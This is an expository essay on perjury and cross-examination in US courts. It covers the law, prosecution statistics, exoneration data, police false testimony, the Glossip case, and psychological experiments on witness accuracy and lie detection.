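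A witness who recants in time has a defence under Section 1623, but he must withdraw the lie outright, not just explain it away. The statute requires that the lie has had no substantial effect or that it is not yet obvious the lie will be exposed. Most federal appeals courts read "or" as "and" and require both conditions, but the Eighth Circuit took the word literally, so either one is enough there.

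Suppose a recording of the crossing turns up the evening after Harris testifies, and he confesses the next morning, before his lie has had any effect. The Eighth Circuit, which reads the statute literally, would protect him from prosecution, but most other courts would not. The literal reading makes lying safer, because a witness can wait and confess only if the lie is about to be exposed. The stricter reading gives a witness in that position less reason to confess. The defence probably prevents few prosecutions, though, because few liars confess so quickly and fully.

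Even when the evidence is good, prosecutors often have other priorities. In *Perjury and False Statements*, Alonso (2014), a former federal prosecutor, agreed with critics that prosecutors rarely want to search civil lawsuits for liars. They more often charge people who lied to a grand jury or to federal investigators, which can be a crime even without an oath. Alonso attributes this to a prosecutor having been present for the lie. Cooter and Emons cite a search that found 25 federal prosecutions in 1998 for perjury in civil cases.

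Cooter and Emons describe three situations in which charges are more likely:

- The government cannot convict the person of the underlying crime. Their example is Alger Hiss, a former State Department official whom the government suspected of spying for the Soviet Union. They write that he was convicted of lying to Congress, but the jury in fact convicted him of lying to a grand jury.
- An official, such as a police officer, lies repeatedly or emphatically in court.
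- Clear proof exists that somebody lied in a civil suit for gain. One surgeon who testified as an expert had repeatedly inflated his credentials, and a clergyman had lied while suing a newspaper over its story about his affair.

Harris fits none of these unless a recording turns up, and even then his case would be a minor one.

The record of one American regulator suggests how much these obstacles matter. In 2010 Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, seek penalties for false or misleading statements made to it, sworn or unsworn. The commission does not need a prosecutor, and it has to show only that the speaker should have known the statement was false or misleading. Alonso doubted that a literally true answer would be a defence. He counted at least six cases that the commission brought or settled between late 2012 and early 2014. Artem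 Obolensky, a bank president, had to pay $250,000 solely for false statements to investigators. Another person had to pay $50,000 for statements that she retracted only after investigators confronted her with proof.

Six cases from one agency is few, but it is more than the four perjury prosecutions TRAC counted for the first part of fiscal 2026. The commission both questions people and brings the cases, so it has an interest in punishing those who lie to it. Under its lower standard of proof, careless people who meant to be honest may also have to pay, as they might under Cooter and Emons's penalty for wrong testimony.

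### A longer sentence without a new trial

Federal judges can punish some perjury without a separate prosecution. If a convicted defendant obstructed justice, including by lying at his own trial, the sentencing guidelines call for raising the offence level by two. The Supreme Court approved the use of this obstruction adjustment for perjury in *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993). Sharon Dunnigan had denied a cocaine conspiracy charge on the stand, and the jury convicted her. An appeals court had worried that longer sentences would discourage defendants from testifying, but the Supreme Court said the right to testify does not include a right to commit perjury.

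A guilty verdict does not automatically justify the adjustment. If the defendant objects, the judge must make her own finding that the testimony met the definition of perjury. A convicted defendant may have been confused, or may have truthfully described acting in self-defence but failed to persuade the jury that it excused him. The guidelines also exempt a defendant who only pleads not guilty or denies the crime while not under oath. The judge needs no new jury and normally decides on the balance of probabilities, which avoids most of the obstacles to a perjury prosecution.

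According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, judges applied the obstruction-of-justice adjustment to 1,355 of 61,239 people in fiscal 2025, or 2.2%. That is over a hundred times the 13 people whose primary guideline was perjury, but not all of the 1,355 had lied. The adjustment also covers threatening witnesses or jurors, forging documents and destroying evidence. It can apply to people who used encryption to avoid detection, and it was applied to 60 of the 810 people who used encryption that year. The Commission does not count perjury separately.

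The rate varies greatly by crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments* reports rates of 15.7% for first-degree murder, 11.7% for second-degree murder and 0.7% for failing to register as a sex offender. People who face long sentences have more to gain by lying, but also by threatening a witness.

The 2.2% is also a poor guide to how often judges punish defendants who lie at trial. About 96% of the people sentenced received a reduction for accepting responsibility, which judges mostly give to people who plead guilty, so most of them never testified at a trial. The rate among defendants who testified and lost may be much higher, but the published tables do not show how many such defendants there were.

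The adjustment usually adds months rather than years to a defendant's sentence. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, two extra levels raise a first offender's range from 18–24 months to 24–30 months. The increase can range from zero at the lowest levels to 68 months at the highest.

Suppose a guilty defendant is certain to be convicted if he tells the truth, and would get 21 months, the middle of the lower range. If he lies, he goes free if the jury believes him and gets 27 months if it doesn't. Lying shortens his expected sentence whenever its chance of success is above 22%. If judges apply the adjustment only half the time, that threshold falls to 12.5%. A defendant who fears the extra months more than he values the chance of acquittal might still tell the truth, but for many defendants the extra months are a modest deterrent.

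The adjustment applies only to defendants who lie and are convicted anyway, because an acquittal leaves no sentence to increase. It therefore works more like *c*, the loss from exposure at trial, than like the later punishment, *p* × *S*, and it grows or shrinks with *d*. It also does not apply to ordinary witnesses, so it would not affect Harris or a prosecution witness who lied.

Adding months to a sentence for lying on the stand can also punish a defendant who told the truth. An innocent person who denies the crime under oath and is wrongly convicted looks to the judge like a guilty person who lied. The judge's separate finding that the defendant lied offers only partial protection, because she has seen the same evidence that misled the jury.

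### Lies that nobody charged

Punishing perjury so rarely also affects later trials. A lawyer can usually prove a witness's perjury conviction from court records. But if nobody prosecuted the lie and the witness denies it, the lawyer normally can't introduce other evidence of it. The same rule would stop Novak's lawyer from introducing other evidence of Harris's lie on an insurance form.

The rule goes back at least to 1696, when Ambrose Rookwood's lawyers tried to prove at his treason trial that the main prosecution witness had committed robbery and other crimes. The judge refused to try those accusations in the middle of another trial. Such evidence takes time, can confuse jurors, and may surprise a witness who had no reason to prepare an answer. Courts make an exception when the earlier lie reveals a bias or a motive to lie in the present case, because that is stronger evidence of lying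 than general dishonesty is.

American courts disagree about whether a lawyer may ask a witness about an earlier judge's decision not to believe them. In *United States v. Dawson* (2006), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said lawyers could ask because a witness's own answer is not outside evidence. The Third Circuit had rejected similar questions because, in its view, they introduce someone else's opinion. The committee that drafts the federal rules sided with the Third Circuit in 2003.

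The District of Columbia's highest local court, which does not have to follow the federal rules, has gone further since 2012 by allowing outside proof that a witness disregarded the duties of the oath in another case. In *Coates v. United States*, a jailhouse informant said that the defendant had confessed to him. Some years earlier, the informant had reported that a man confessed to a different murder, but that man had been in custody when it happened. The court held that the defence could prove the earlier fabrication, for which the informant had apparently never been punished.

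Jurors may trust sworn testimony partly because they assume that a liar risks prison. A witness who has lied under oath without punishment has reason to think he can do it again. This matters most for police officers and informants, who may testify for the government many times. Only prosecutors can charge them with perjury, and a conviction would damage their credibility in every later case where prosecutors needed them. When defence lawyers can prove the earlier lie, the witness loses credibility without a prosecutor's help, so exposure becomes more likely but formal punishment does not.

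Opponents of this kind of evidence can fairly object that an officer wrongly accused of lying in one trial would have to defend himself in every later one. Jurors might also give one old lie too much weight. Judges can reduce both risks by admitting only lies that the defence can prove quickly, as it could in *Coates* by showing where the other man was on the day of the murder.

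## False testimony that was believed

A verdict does not show whether jurors believed a lie, so somebody has to prove the testimony false afterwards. Innocent prisoners have the strongest reason to try. The National Registry of Exonerations, which three American universities run, collects their cases. By December 2025 it had recorded 3,754 exonerations since 1989, according to its *All Graphs* page.

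The National Registry of Exonerations records which cases involved a lie by someone other than the prisoner. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) found perjury or false accusation in 106 of that year's 147 exonerations (72%). Sloan and Cebak's *Criminal Exonerations* (2024) breaks down the registry's data from about 2023 by crime, and *Exonerations US 1989 2012 Key Figures* does the same for the earlier years.

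| Crime | Share with perjury or false accusation, 1989–2012 | Share in data from about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Child sex abuse | 74% of 102 | 85% |
| Murder (all homicides in the earlier data) | 64% of 416 | 73% |
| Drug possession | none given | 65% |
| Sexual assault | 23% of 203 | 45% |
| Robbery | 17% of 47 | none given |
| All crimes | none given | 64% |

Robbery victims usually don't know the robber, so wrongful robbery convictions are more likely to come from an honest misidentification than from a lie. In the earlier data, mistaken identification contributed to about 80% of both the robbery and the sexual assault cases. In child abuse cases, the accuser and the accused often know each other and the dispute is over whether anything happened, so a wrongful conviction usually requires a false accusation. The share of sexual assault cases involving false accusations probably rose because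 DNA tests cleared many men misidentified by strangers in the early years, and fewer such cases remain.

Two cases involve lies that are especially hard to expose by questioning. In 1998 a Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary after a man from the neighbourhood said he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. The two later met in prison, where the man said he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Because he had been at the scene, he could describe it from memory and had to invent only the name. In the other case, an acquaintance of Gilbert Merritt testified in Virginia that Merritt had confessed to her his part in a murder. A private conversation leaves no physical evidence for a lawyer to ask about. She later recanted and said that a detective had coerced her.

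### How a case enters the registry

*Jessica Weinstock Paredes Declaration with Attachments* (2023) explains that an exoneration requires new evidence of innocence and an official act that clears the person, such as a pardon or a dismissal of the charges. The registry relies on public information, does not itself judge guilt, and leaves out convictions that courts reversed on purely procedural grounds. Not everyone uses the word this way. NYU Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a court's complaint that a district attorney's office had created a "false impression" that all the convictions it helped undo were exonerations, although some of the people were not innocent.

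According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*, the registry's category also includes unsworn statements that would have been perjury under oath. Some of the exonerated never had a trial, so nobody cross-examined the witness against them. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before laboratory tests showed they had none.

A few police scandals can change exoneration totals a great deal. The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026) reproduces the registry's account of 2022, when 99 of 105 drug exonerations came from the county that includes Chicago, after the discovery that Sergeant Ronald Watts and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. The registry also learns of many cases late. It has raised its 2024 total from 147 to 158, and its 2025 total, which was 97 as of April 2026, will probably rise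 too.

The 72% is therefore not the share of trials in which a witness lied, and it may not be the share of wrongful convictions that lies caused. Suppose that courts convict 1,000 innocent people, 300 because of a lie and 700 because of an honest mistake. If 10% of the lies and 2% of the mistakes later come to light, the registry receives 30 cases of lying and 14 of error, and lying appears to explain 68% of wrongful convictions instead of 30%. If DNA evidence instead exposes 2% of the lies and 10% of the mistakes, the registry receives 6 cases of lying and 70 of error, and the share falls to 8%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rates of discovery.

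The registry is even less useful for estimating the exposure rate, *d*, which requires counting both the lies juries caught and the lies they missed. The registry holds only some of the missed lies. It doesn't record false alibis that freed guilty people or lies that helped convict guilty people. Its data do set a large minimum for the number of missed lies. If about 64% of the cases involve a lie, more than 2,000 Americans have been convicted since 1989 with the help of false accusations, and clearing them took new evidence of innocence.

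### Police officers

The registry counted perjury by an official in 39 of 147 cases in its 2024 report. In its 2025 report, quoted by Levy (2026) in *April 29; National Registry*, the figure was 30 of 97.

These cases do not include what many lawyers consider the most common police lie. American judges can exclude drugs or guns that the police found in an illegal search, so an officer may be tempted to swear that the suspect dropped the drugs on the pavement or agreed to the search. The suspect usually did have the drugs, so no one later proves the suspect innocent and the case never reaches the registry.

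In a study published in 1992, Myron Orfield interviewed a few dozen Chicago judges, prosecutors and public defenders. On average they believed that police committed perjury about 20% of the time. The public defenders put the figure at 53% for testimony about searches. About half of those interviewed thought that, at least half the time, the prosecutor "knows or has reason to know" that police are fabricating evidence at hearings about searches. Most of the 26 Chicago narcotics officers Orfield interviewed for an earlier study agreed that police shade the facts to justify a search.

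These are opinions from a small number of people in one city, and "20% of the time" could refer to hearings, cases or officers. The gap between the groups suggests that people's jobs strongly influence their answers. But if people in the courtroom often believe an officer is lying, the questioning may have exposed the lie, and the lie may have succeeded anyway. Under the simple model of deterrence, a witness gains nothing once the court recognises the lie, but a judge who dislikes freeing a guilty defendant can accept testimony that she doubts.

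The Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported in 1994 that officers called false testimony by police "testilying". It thought falsification was probably the most common form of police corruption facing the courts, especially in drug and gun arrests, but it did not measure a rate. The law professor Christopher Slobogin argued in 1996 that officers lie about searches because they are sure the defendant is guilty and see the rules as an obstacle, and that prosecutors and judges tolerate it for similar reasons. He favoured punishing illegal searches with damages instead of excluding the evidence. In the deterrence formula, this would reduce *g*, what an officer gains by lying, without requiring more prosecutions.

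Joseph Goldstein of the New York Times reported in 2018 that he had found more than 25 occasions since January 2015 when judges or prosecutors concluded that an important part of a New York police officer's testimony was probably untrue. The count is a minimum because most prosecutions end in a guilty plea before any officer testifies.

An older and much higher figure comes from paternity disputes, where the polygraph examiners Richard Arther and John Reid reported in 1954 that 93% of the parties they tested had lied. Arther and Reid made their living from the test, and they decided who was lying using a machine that records signs of stress, which honest people also show. If a man and a woman contradict each other about whether they slept together, at least one of them is lying, so a rate of 50% would not be surprising. No independent evidence supports a rate as high as 93%, and the parties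 were talking to an examiner, not testifying in court.

### Glossip v. Oklahoma

In January 1997 Justin Sneed, a 19-year-old handyman, beat Barry Van Treese to death with a baseball bat at the Oklahoma City motel Van Treese owned. Sneed said the manager, Richard Glossip, had promised him money to do it. In return for testifying against Glossip, Sneed avoided a possible death sentence and received life in prison without parole. A jury convicted Glossip in 1998. An Oklahoma court ordered a new trial because his lawyer had defended him inadequately, and in 2004 a second jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. Glossip had misled the police after the killing, but Sneed's testimony was the only direct evidence that he had ordered it.

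At the second trial, the prosecutor asked Sneed about his medication. He answered that the jail had given him lithium after he asked for something for a cold, that he didn't know why, and that he had never seen a psychiatrist. A jail psychiatrist had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and prescribed the lithium. The prosecutor's handwritten notes from a pretrial conversation with Sneed mention lithium and what appears to be a garbled version of the psychiatrist's name. She did not correct his answer, and the state did not give Glossip's lawyers the notes until January 2023.

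The jury already knew that Sneed had killed a man, changed his story to the police and made a deal to save his life, and Glossip's lawyers could question him about all of that. But they did not have the notes that contradicted his answer about the psychiatrist, and it is hard to get a witness to take back a flat denial without a document. Novak's lawyer would be in the same position if the police had kept their roadside note from her.

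The rule that Glossip relied on comes from *Napue v. Illinois* (1959). A witness serving a long sentence for murder had testified that nobody had promised him anything for his testimony. The prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence but did not correct him. The Supreme Court held that a conviction violates due process if the state knowingly uses false testimony or lets it stand uncorrected. The defendant gets a new trial if there is any reasonable likelihood that the false testimony affected the verdict. The rule covers false testimony that bears only on a witness's credibility, and it does not require proof of perjury. It therefore applied even if Sneed did not understand what he was being treated for, because his answer was false and the prosecutor knew it.

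In February 2025 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Glossip. Oklahoma's attorney general had conceded the error, but the state's highest criminal court had refused to accept the concession. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for five justices that the case depended on whether jurors believed Sneed, and that correcting his testimony would have shown them he was willing to lie to them under oath, which is worse than having once lied to the police. Justice Amy Coney Barrett would have sent the case back to the Oklahoma court to reconsider. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the notes were ambiguous and that the defence had long had a report mentioning the lithium. Justice Neil Gorsuch took no part.

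The attorney general announced in June 2025 that the state would try Glossip again, without seeking the death penalty. The court did not find him innocent, so its ruling would not by itself put him in the registry.

Glossip won relief under *Napue* more than 20 years after his second trial, and only because the notes survived and a new attorney general released them. Withheld evidence is common among known wrongful convictions. According to the registry, officials failed to disclose favourable evidence in 95 of the 147 exonerations in its 2024 report and knowingly presented perjured testimony in 11.

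### Do courts trust cross-examination too much?

In *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* (2024), Lisa Kern Griffin, a law professor at Duke University, argues that the reputation of cross-examination is itself harmful. She claims that courts treat the chance to question a witness as proof that the testimony is reliable, then admit weak evidence and later refuse to look for mistakes. She thinks the underlying error is the belief that jurors can spot a liar by watching him, which psychologists' experiments do not support.

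The right to confront witnesses often requires little more than their presence. In *State v. White*, a Louisiana case, a witness accused the defendant of a fatal shooting in a videotaped police interview, then lost his memory in an unrelated accident. At trial he could give his age and address but remembered neither the shooting nor the interview. The jury watched the video and convicted the defendant. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the Constitution did not guarantee "meaningful or effective" cross-examination. The appeals court relied on *United States v. Owens*, in which the Supreme Court had accepted a prison guard's identification of his attacker although he could no longer explain its basis. Unlike the witness in *White*, the guard remembered making the identification.

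Courts also limit the questions that might reveal a motive to lie. About half of the known wrongful convictions for capital murder involved witnesses who had received lighter charges or sentences, according to Griffin. In one cocaine case, a witness testified after prosecutors dropped a firearms charge that could have meant 35 years in prison. The judge let the defence establish that he had a deal, but not how many years he had avoided. Courts that exclude the number worry that jurors will think about punishment instead of guilt. But a jury that hears only of a "substantial" sentence can't tell whether the witness was avoiding three years or 35.

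When defendants object to a suggestive police line-up or a doubtful forensic method, judges often answer that the defence can cross-examine. Cross-examination helps little if the witness is sincere. An eyewitness who has picked the wrong man becomes surer with each retelling, and laboratory analysts seldom admit under questioning that they might be wrong. Griffin points out that no DNA exoneration has been traced to out-of-court testimony that the defence couldn't test, whereas many involved witnesses who testified in person. But the rules keep most such untested statements out of trials, which weakens the comparison.

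A conviction is harder to challenge when the witness was cross-examined. Appeals courts defer to the judge or jury who saw the witness testify, although they could check the transcript for contradictions. A defendant whose lawyer cross-examined witnesses badly can seldom show that better questions would have changed the result, because the record doesn't contain the answers. Before DNA evidence cleared Gary Dotson of rape in 1989, his accuser said that she had made the story up. Prosecutors, the judge, the state's review board and the governor of Illinois all discounted her recantation, partly because she had told the original story under cross-examination.

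Griffin supports her argument with court decisions, but doesn't measure how often judges would have ruled differently if they had trusted cross-examination less. A judge who cites cross-examination when rejecting an appeal may have other reasons, such as wanting cases to end. Her remedy, which doesn't depend on that measurement, is to give defendants more access to the prosecution's records, money for their own experts, and lawyers with time to prepare. Glossip's lawyers, for example, would have gained more from a page of notes than from another day of cross-examination.

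### Lies that nobody told

Griffin does not want to abolish cross-examination. She accepts that it can test a rewarded witness for consistency and reveal gaps in the prosecution's case, and that someone keeping up an invented story may slip up. She mainly disputes the idea that jurors can spot a liar by facial expression, and Wigmore's claim can still hold without that idea if the questions concern what the witness says. Sanchirico's theory depends on contradictions rather than demeanor.

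The evidence against cross-examination also comes mostly from its failures. When questioning exposes a false accusation, the jury acquits and no registry records the case. There is also no record of the witness who decided not to lie because he expected to be questioned, or of the lawyer who asked a friend like Reed a few hard questions in her office and decided not to call him. Suppose 1,000 people would lie if nobody could cross-examine them, the prospect of questioning deters 500, and jurors catch 150 of the rest. Cross-examination would then miss 70% of the liars who testify, although it would have prevented or exposed 650 of the 1,000 lies.

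The best argument for cross-examination is that it deters people from lying, but court records can neither confirm nor refute this. If 1,000 people were willing to lie and cross-examination deterred 500 of them, the trials would look exactly the same as if only 500 had been willing to lie and it had deterred none, so any figure for the number deterred is an assumption.

Fear of cross-examination probably affects some liars much more than others. Someone who has never been in court may expect a clever lawyer to expose them, as happens in films. A narcotics officer who has testified fifty times knows how the questions usually go and has less to fear from them.

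The same fear keeps honest people from testifying. Griffin notes that prosecutors can often question defendants about their criminal records, and that defendants later found innocent seem to have decided whether to testify based more on such risks than on what they had to say. A man with an old burglary conviction may stay silent even though he has a true alibi, and jurors tend to assume that an innocent person would have testified.

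## Experiments on cross-examined witnesses and the people who judge them

Because psychologists stage the event themselves, they can check a witness's answers for accuracy before and after cross-examination, which trial records don't allow. Their experiments test whether cross-examination makes those answers more accurate and, separately, whether it helps observers tell true answers from false ones. A witness might give worse answers under pressure and still help the jury, if jurors could see why her answers had changed.

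### Children's answers

Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, psychologists at the University of Otago in New Zealand, published an experiment in 2003 with questions modelled on court transcripts. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes the experiment. The researchers took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what had happened, along with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had tried on handcuffs, and filmed their answers.

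Eight months later, the children watched the film, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. The interviewer asked confusing and leading questions and gave reasons for disbelieving each child, such as that somebody had told the child what to say. Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, and their final answers were about as accurate as guessing. This was true even of the children who had begun with four right answers, so they must have changed about half of them.

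When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds, these older children changed fewer answers than the younger ones had. They were more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a right answer, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

Children can become less accurate simply from being interviewed again. To measure this, O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original plain questions a second time and cross-examined others. Accuracy fell in both groups, but it fell several times further after cross-examination, so the style of questioning caused most of the decline among the cross-examined children.

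Cross-examination seems to have made the children's answers less accurate without damaging their memories. In another experiment, a different adult asked the children the plain questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its original level. It also made no difference whether the cross-examination came a few days or eight months after the first interview. The children probably still knew the right answers but gave way to an adult who seemed sure they were wrong.

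Zajac and colleagues read transcripts of real trials in which children aged 5 to 13 testified about sexual abuse, and found that 75% changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination. Some withdrew the accusation. The transcripts can't show how many of these changes were corrections.

### Adults' answers

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed adults a video of a mock crime. Half of them then picked up false details by discussing it with another participant. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone using normal courtroom techniques. The researchers had told the barrister which four changes to each person's account would help an imaginary client, and 73% of the witnesses made at least one, though none made all four. The witnesses changed both right and wrong answers, and their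 accuracy fell by 26%. Those who had heard no false details ended up no more accurate than those who had.

Wade and Spearing (2022), in *The effect of cross-examination style questions on adult eyewitness accuracy*, compared the kinds of question that lawyers ask. In their first experiment, 181 adults watched an online sequence of still images of a woman stealing things from a university department, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later, 30 of them answered plain questions again. The other 151 answered a mixture of plain questions, questions containing "not" once or twice, and leading questions, some of which came with a claim that most people had given the opposite answer.

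The questions containing "not" made people less accurate, while the leading questions made little difference. Under this mixture of questions, people changed 53% of their wrong first answers and 32% of their right ones. But about 77% of their first answers had been right, so they changed 724 right answers and only 369 wrong ones, and accuracy fell to about 65%. At those rates of change, the questioning would have improved the testimony only if fewer than about 62% of the first answers had been right. The effect of cross-examination therefore depends partly on how accurate the testimony was to begin with.

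The drop from 77% to 65% overstates the harm done by the style of questioning, because accuracy also fell, from 73% to 65%, among the 30 people who heard only plain questions. Some of the errors were probably misunderstandings. If the lockers in the images were blue, Wade and Spearing counted "no" as the right answer to "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", but many people would say "yes" to mean that they were blue. Witnesses who added an explanation in their own words were more accurate, especially on such questions.

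A second experiment, with 352 adults, used mostly plain questions and one question in each of the other styles. The leading questions always suggested a wrong answer, yet people answered them more accurately than plain ones. People resisted wrong suggestions even though odd questions were rare, which counts against Wade and Spearing's suspicion that the many odd questions in the first experiment had put people on their guard. They did best on leading questions followed by further pressure, but that result excludes the 66 cases in which the person had already accepted the wrong suggestion. The witnesses also read the questions on a screen, and a barrister is harder to resist than written text, which may be why Valentine and Maras found that so many adults gave way.

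### Witnesses who begin with a lie

Most of these witnesses were trying to be honest, so the experiments mainly measure what cross-examination does to true accounts. Many countries have made testifying easier for children but left cross-examination much as it was. Fogliati and Bussey point out in *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports of neutral and transgressive events* that this is partly because people assume cross-examination promotes the truth.

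In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, the same two psychologists tested cross-examination on children who lied. They coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in their first interview. More of them then told the truth under cross-examination than in a repeat of the first interview. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations, and it made children less accurate about harmless events.

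Both results could have the same cause. If a lawyer presses every witness to abandon his first answer, a liar who gives way tells the truth and an honest witness who gives way says something false. If 40% of each group give way, the lawyer gets the truth from 40% of the liars, but a juror who sees a witness give way learns nothing about whether his first answer was true.

A third possibility is a witness who sincerely believes something false because others have suggested it. In a study by Crossman, Segovia and Miller, described by Zajac and colleagues, interviewers repeatedly suggested false details about an event to children aged three to five who had seen it. Three months later, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 of the children however they chose. Many children who had come to believe false details gave accurate answers under cross-examination. But with only 12 children, the overall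 improvement could have been due to chance.

### Judging a witness by watching

American courts tell jurors to weigh how a witness behaves on the stand. In 1998 the Supreme Court repeated the maxim that "the jury is the lie detector", which Griffin quotes in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*. Experiments give this maxim little support. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports, in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies (the exposure rate, *d*) and disbelieved 39% of the true statements (the false alarm rate, *f*).

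People were better at telling lies from truth when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see him, which suggests that what a witness says is more useful than how he looks. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed also looked more deceptive. This works against innocent defendants, who want to be believed as much as guilty ones do.

Domagalski, Gongola and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting children's true and false denials of wrongdoing*, ran two studies that varied how interviewers questioned children. They concluded that adults are also not good at detecting children's false denials.

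In most of the studies Bond and DePaulo combined, the judges couldn't question the speaker or compare his story with other evidence. Their 54% accuracy is therefore evidence against using demeanour as a guide to honesty, but not against the kind of cross-examination Sanchirico defends, in which the questioner looks for contradictions.

### Holding evidence back

Questioners who have evidence can detect lies much more accurately if they don't reveal it too early. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. Some of the suspects had committed a staged theft. The trainees had evidence that linked their suspect to the scene but that an innocent suspect could explain. Those who had learned to ask about the relevant facts before revealing the evidence judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for those without the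 training.

Harris's case shows why the order matters. Suppose Novak's lawyer has the police officer's note that Harris said "red" at the roadside. If she begins with the note, Harris can say that he was dazed. If she first asks whether he spoke to anyone at the scene, whether he was thinking clearly, and what he told them, he has to answer without knowing about the note. He may say that he was alert and told the officer that the light was green. The note then contradicts him on two points, and he has ruled out his best excuse. Griffin calls the courtroom version of this tactic a "commit-and-contradict maneuver".

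These questions are less dangerous for an honest witness because she has no reason to avoid the facts in the note. If she was dazed, she will probably say so when the lawyer asks. Withholding the evidence can therefore raise *d* while lowering *f*, whereas a more suspicious jury raises both.

The 85.4% comes from about 41 interviews, so chance alone could have moved it by ten points or more in either direction. The technique also requires evidence to hold back, which doesn't always exist, and a suspect who doesn't know what that evidence is. Harris's lawyer would probably have seen the note before the trial and helped him prepare an explanation.

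### Witnesses who are wrong but not lying

A cyclist who looked at the wrong signal and swears that it was green has nothing to hide, so he will not contradict himself to avoid the evidence. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, argues that cross-examination is a poor way to expose mistaken witnesses like him because courts developed it to deal with liars. Drawing on Langbein's history, he describes English courts in the 1730s letting defence lawyers question prosecution witnesses. The government was paying rewards for testimony that led to convictions and granting immunity to criminals who testified against their partners, which gave both groups of witnesses a reason to lie.

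Wigmore thought that cross-examination could also bring out facts that a witness knew but had not mentioned. Epstein, a law professor who had defended clients in mistaken-identification cases, objects that a mistaken eyewitness usually doesn't know the facts that would undermine her. She doesn't know that she was looking at the robber's gun and not his face, or that people are worse at recognising faces of another race. A lawyer can get her to say that the robbery was terrifying, but not that extreme fear makes memory less reliable. She is more likely to reply that she will never forget his face. In polling that Epstein cites, 39% of potential jurors thought violence made a witness's account more reliable, so the lawyer's question may make them trust her more.

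Even well-chosen facts may not convince a jury that a witness is wrong. Jennifer Thompson identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had assaulted her. Cotton's lawyer established that she had not been wearing her glasses during the assault and had at first picked out two photographs. The room had also been almost dark. The jury believed her, but DNA evidence later cleared Cotton.

Witnesses who agree can also be wrong. Epstein retells a case from a 1932 book by the law professor Edwin Borchard in which 17 people identified the same innocent man as the person who had cashed bad cheques. When the police caught the real offender, he was several inches different in height and looked nothing like him. Two liars would probably need luck to agree on details they hadn't foreseen, but honest witnesses can all make the same mistake if the police show them the same suspect in the same suggestive way.

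Mock-jury experiments support Epstein. In 1979 Gary Wells, Rod Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson staged thefts in front of unsuspecting people, asked them to pick the thief from photographs, and had some of them cross-examined before mock jurors. The jurors believed about 80% of the witnesses, whether or not the witness had picked the right person. In a 1981 experiment, Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel varied how well the witnesses could see the thief, and found that jurors gave some weight to a bad view, but far too little. The share of witnesses who identified the thief correctly ranged from about a third to about three-quarters, but the share whom jurors believed ranged only from about 62% to 77%.

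A cross-examiner's experience may not make much difference. Epstein cites an experiment, described by the lawyer James Doyle, in which beginners and experienced cross-examiners questioned an eyewitness before mock juries, and their results did not differ significantly.

When somebody tells an eyewitness before the trial that she picked the right suspect, observers find it harder to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, showed 128 people either the direct examination alone or the direct examination followed by cross-examination. Cross-examination didn't restore viewers' ability to tell the two kinds of witness apart.

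Cross-examination can expose a mistake when the witness knows a fact that reveals it. Griffin describes a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny* in which an eyewitness is sure that two young men entered a shop just before he heard gunshots. He also knows that he cooked grits in between, which he knows takes 20 minutes. When the lawyer makes him put the two facts together, he sees that he may have been wrong. Epstein recommends a more realistic technique, in which the lawyer takes the witness through a robbery one action at a time to show jurors how briefly she could have looked at the robber's face. Jurors may still believe that a brief look was enough.

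According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, cross-examination can protect a defendant only if the lawyer knows what makes eyewitnesses unreliable and the jurors understand why it matters and can apply it to the case. Usually none of these conditions can be taken for granted. Epstein therefore wants more expert testimony about memory, or detailed instructions from the judge. He cites an experiment in which mock jurors who heard instructions summarising the psychological findings were less likely to favour conviction before deliberating. But jurors who became suspicious of every eyewitness would also convict less often, without being any better at spotting the mistaken ones.

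### What jurors make of a changed answer

In experiments, cross-examination sometimes helps the people judging a witness even when it makes the witness less accurate. In 1988 Turtle and Wells showed a film of a staged child abduction to adults and to children aged 8 and 12, and questioned them the next day. All three groups answered less accurately under cross-examination than under direct examination. But when mock jurors watched recordings of the questioning and tried to work out what had happened in the film, cross-examination helped them more than direct examination did. Turtle and Wells didn't report what they asked, so it's hard to tell whether their questions resembled a lawyer's.

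Jurors may consider how a witness was questioned when they judge a changed answer. In a 2012 experiment by Zajac and Hayne, mock jurors considered a case in which a child withdrew an accusation of abuse under cross-examination. The retraction significantly reduced convictions only when the questions had been suitable for a child. Discounting retractions made under unsuitable questioning protects an honest child whom a lawyer has confused, but a child who lied and then tells the truth under harsh questioning may not be believed.

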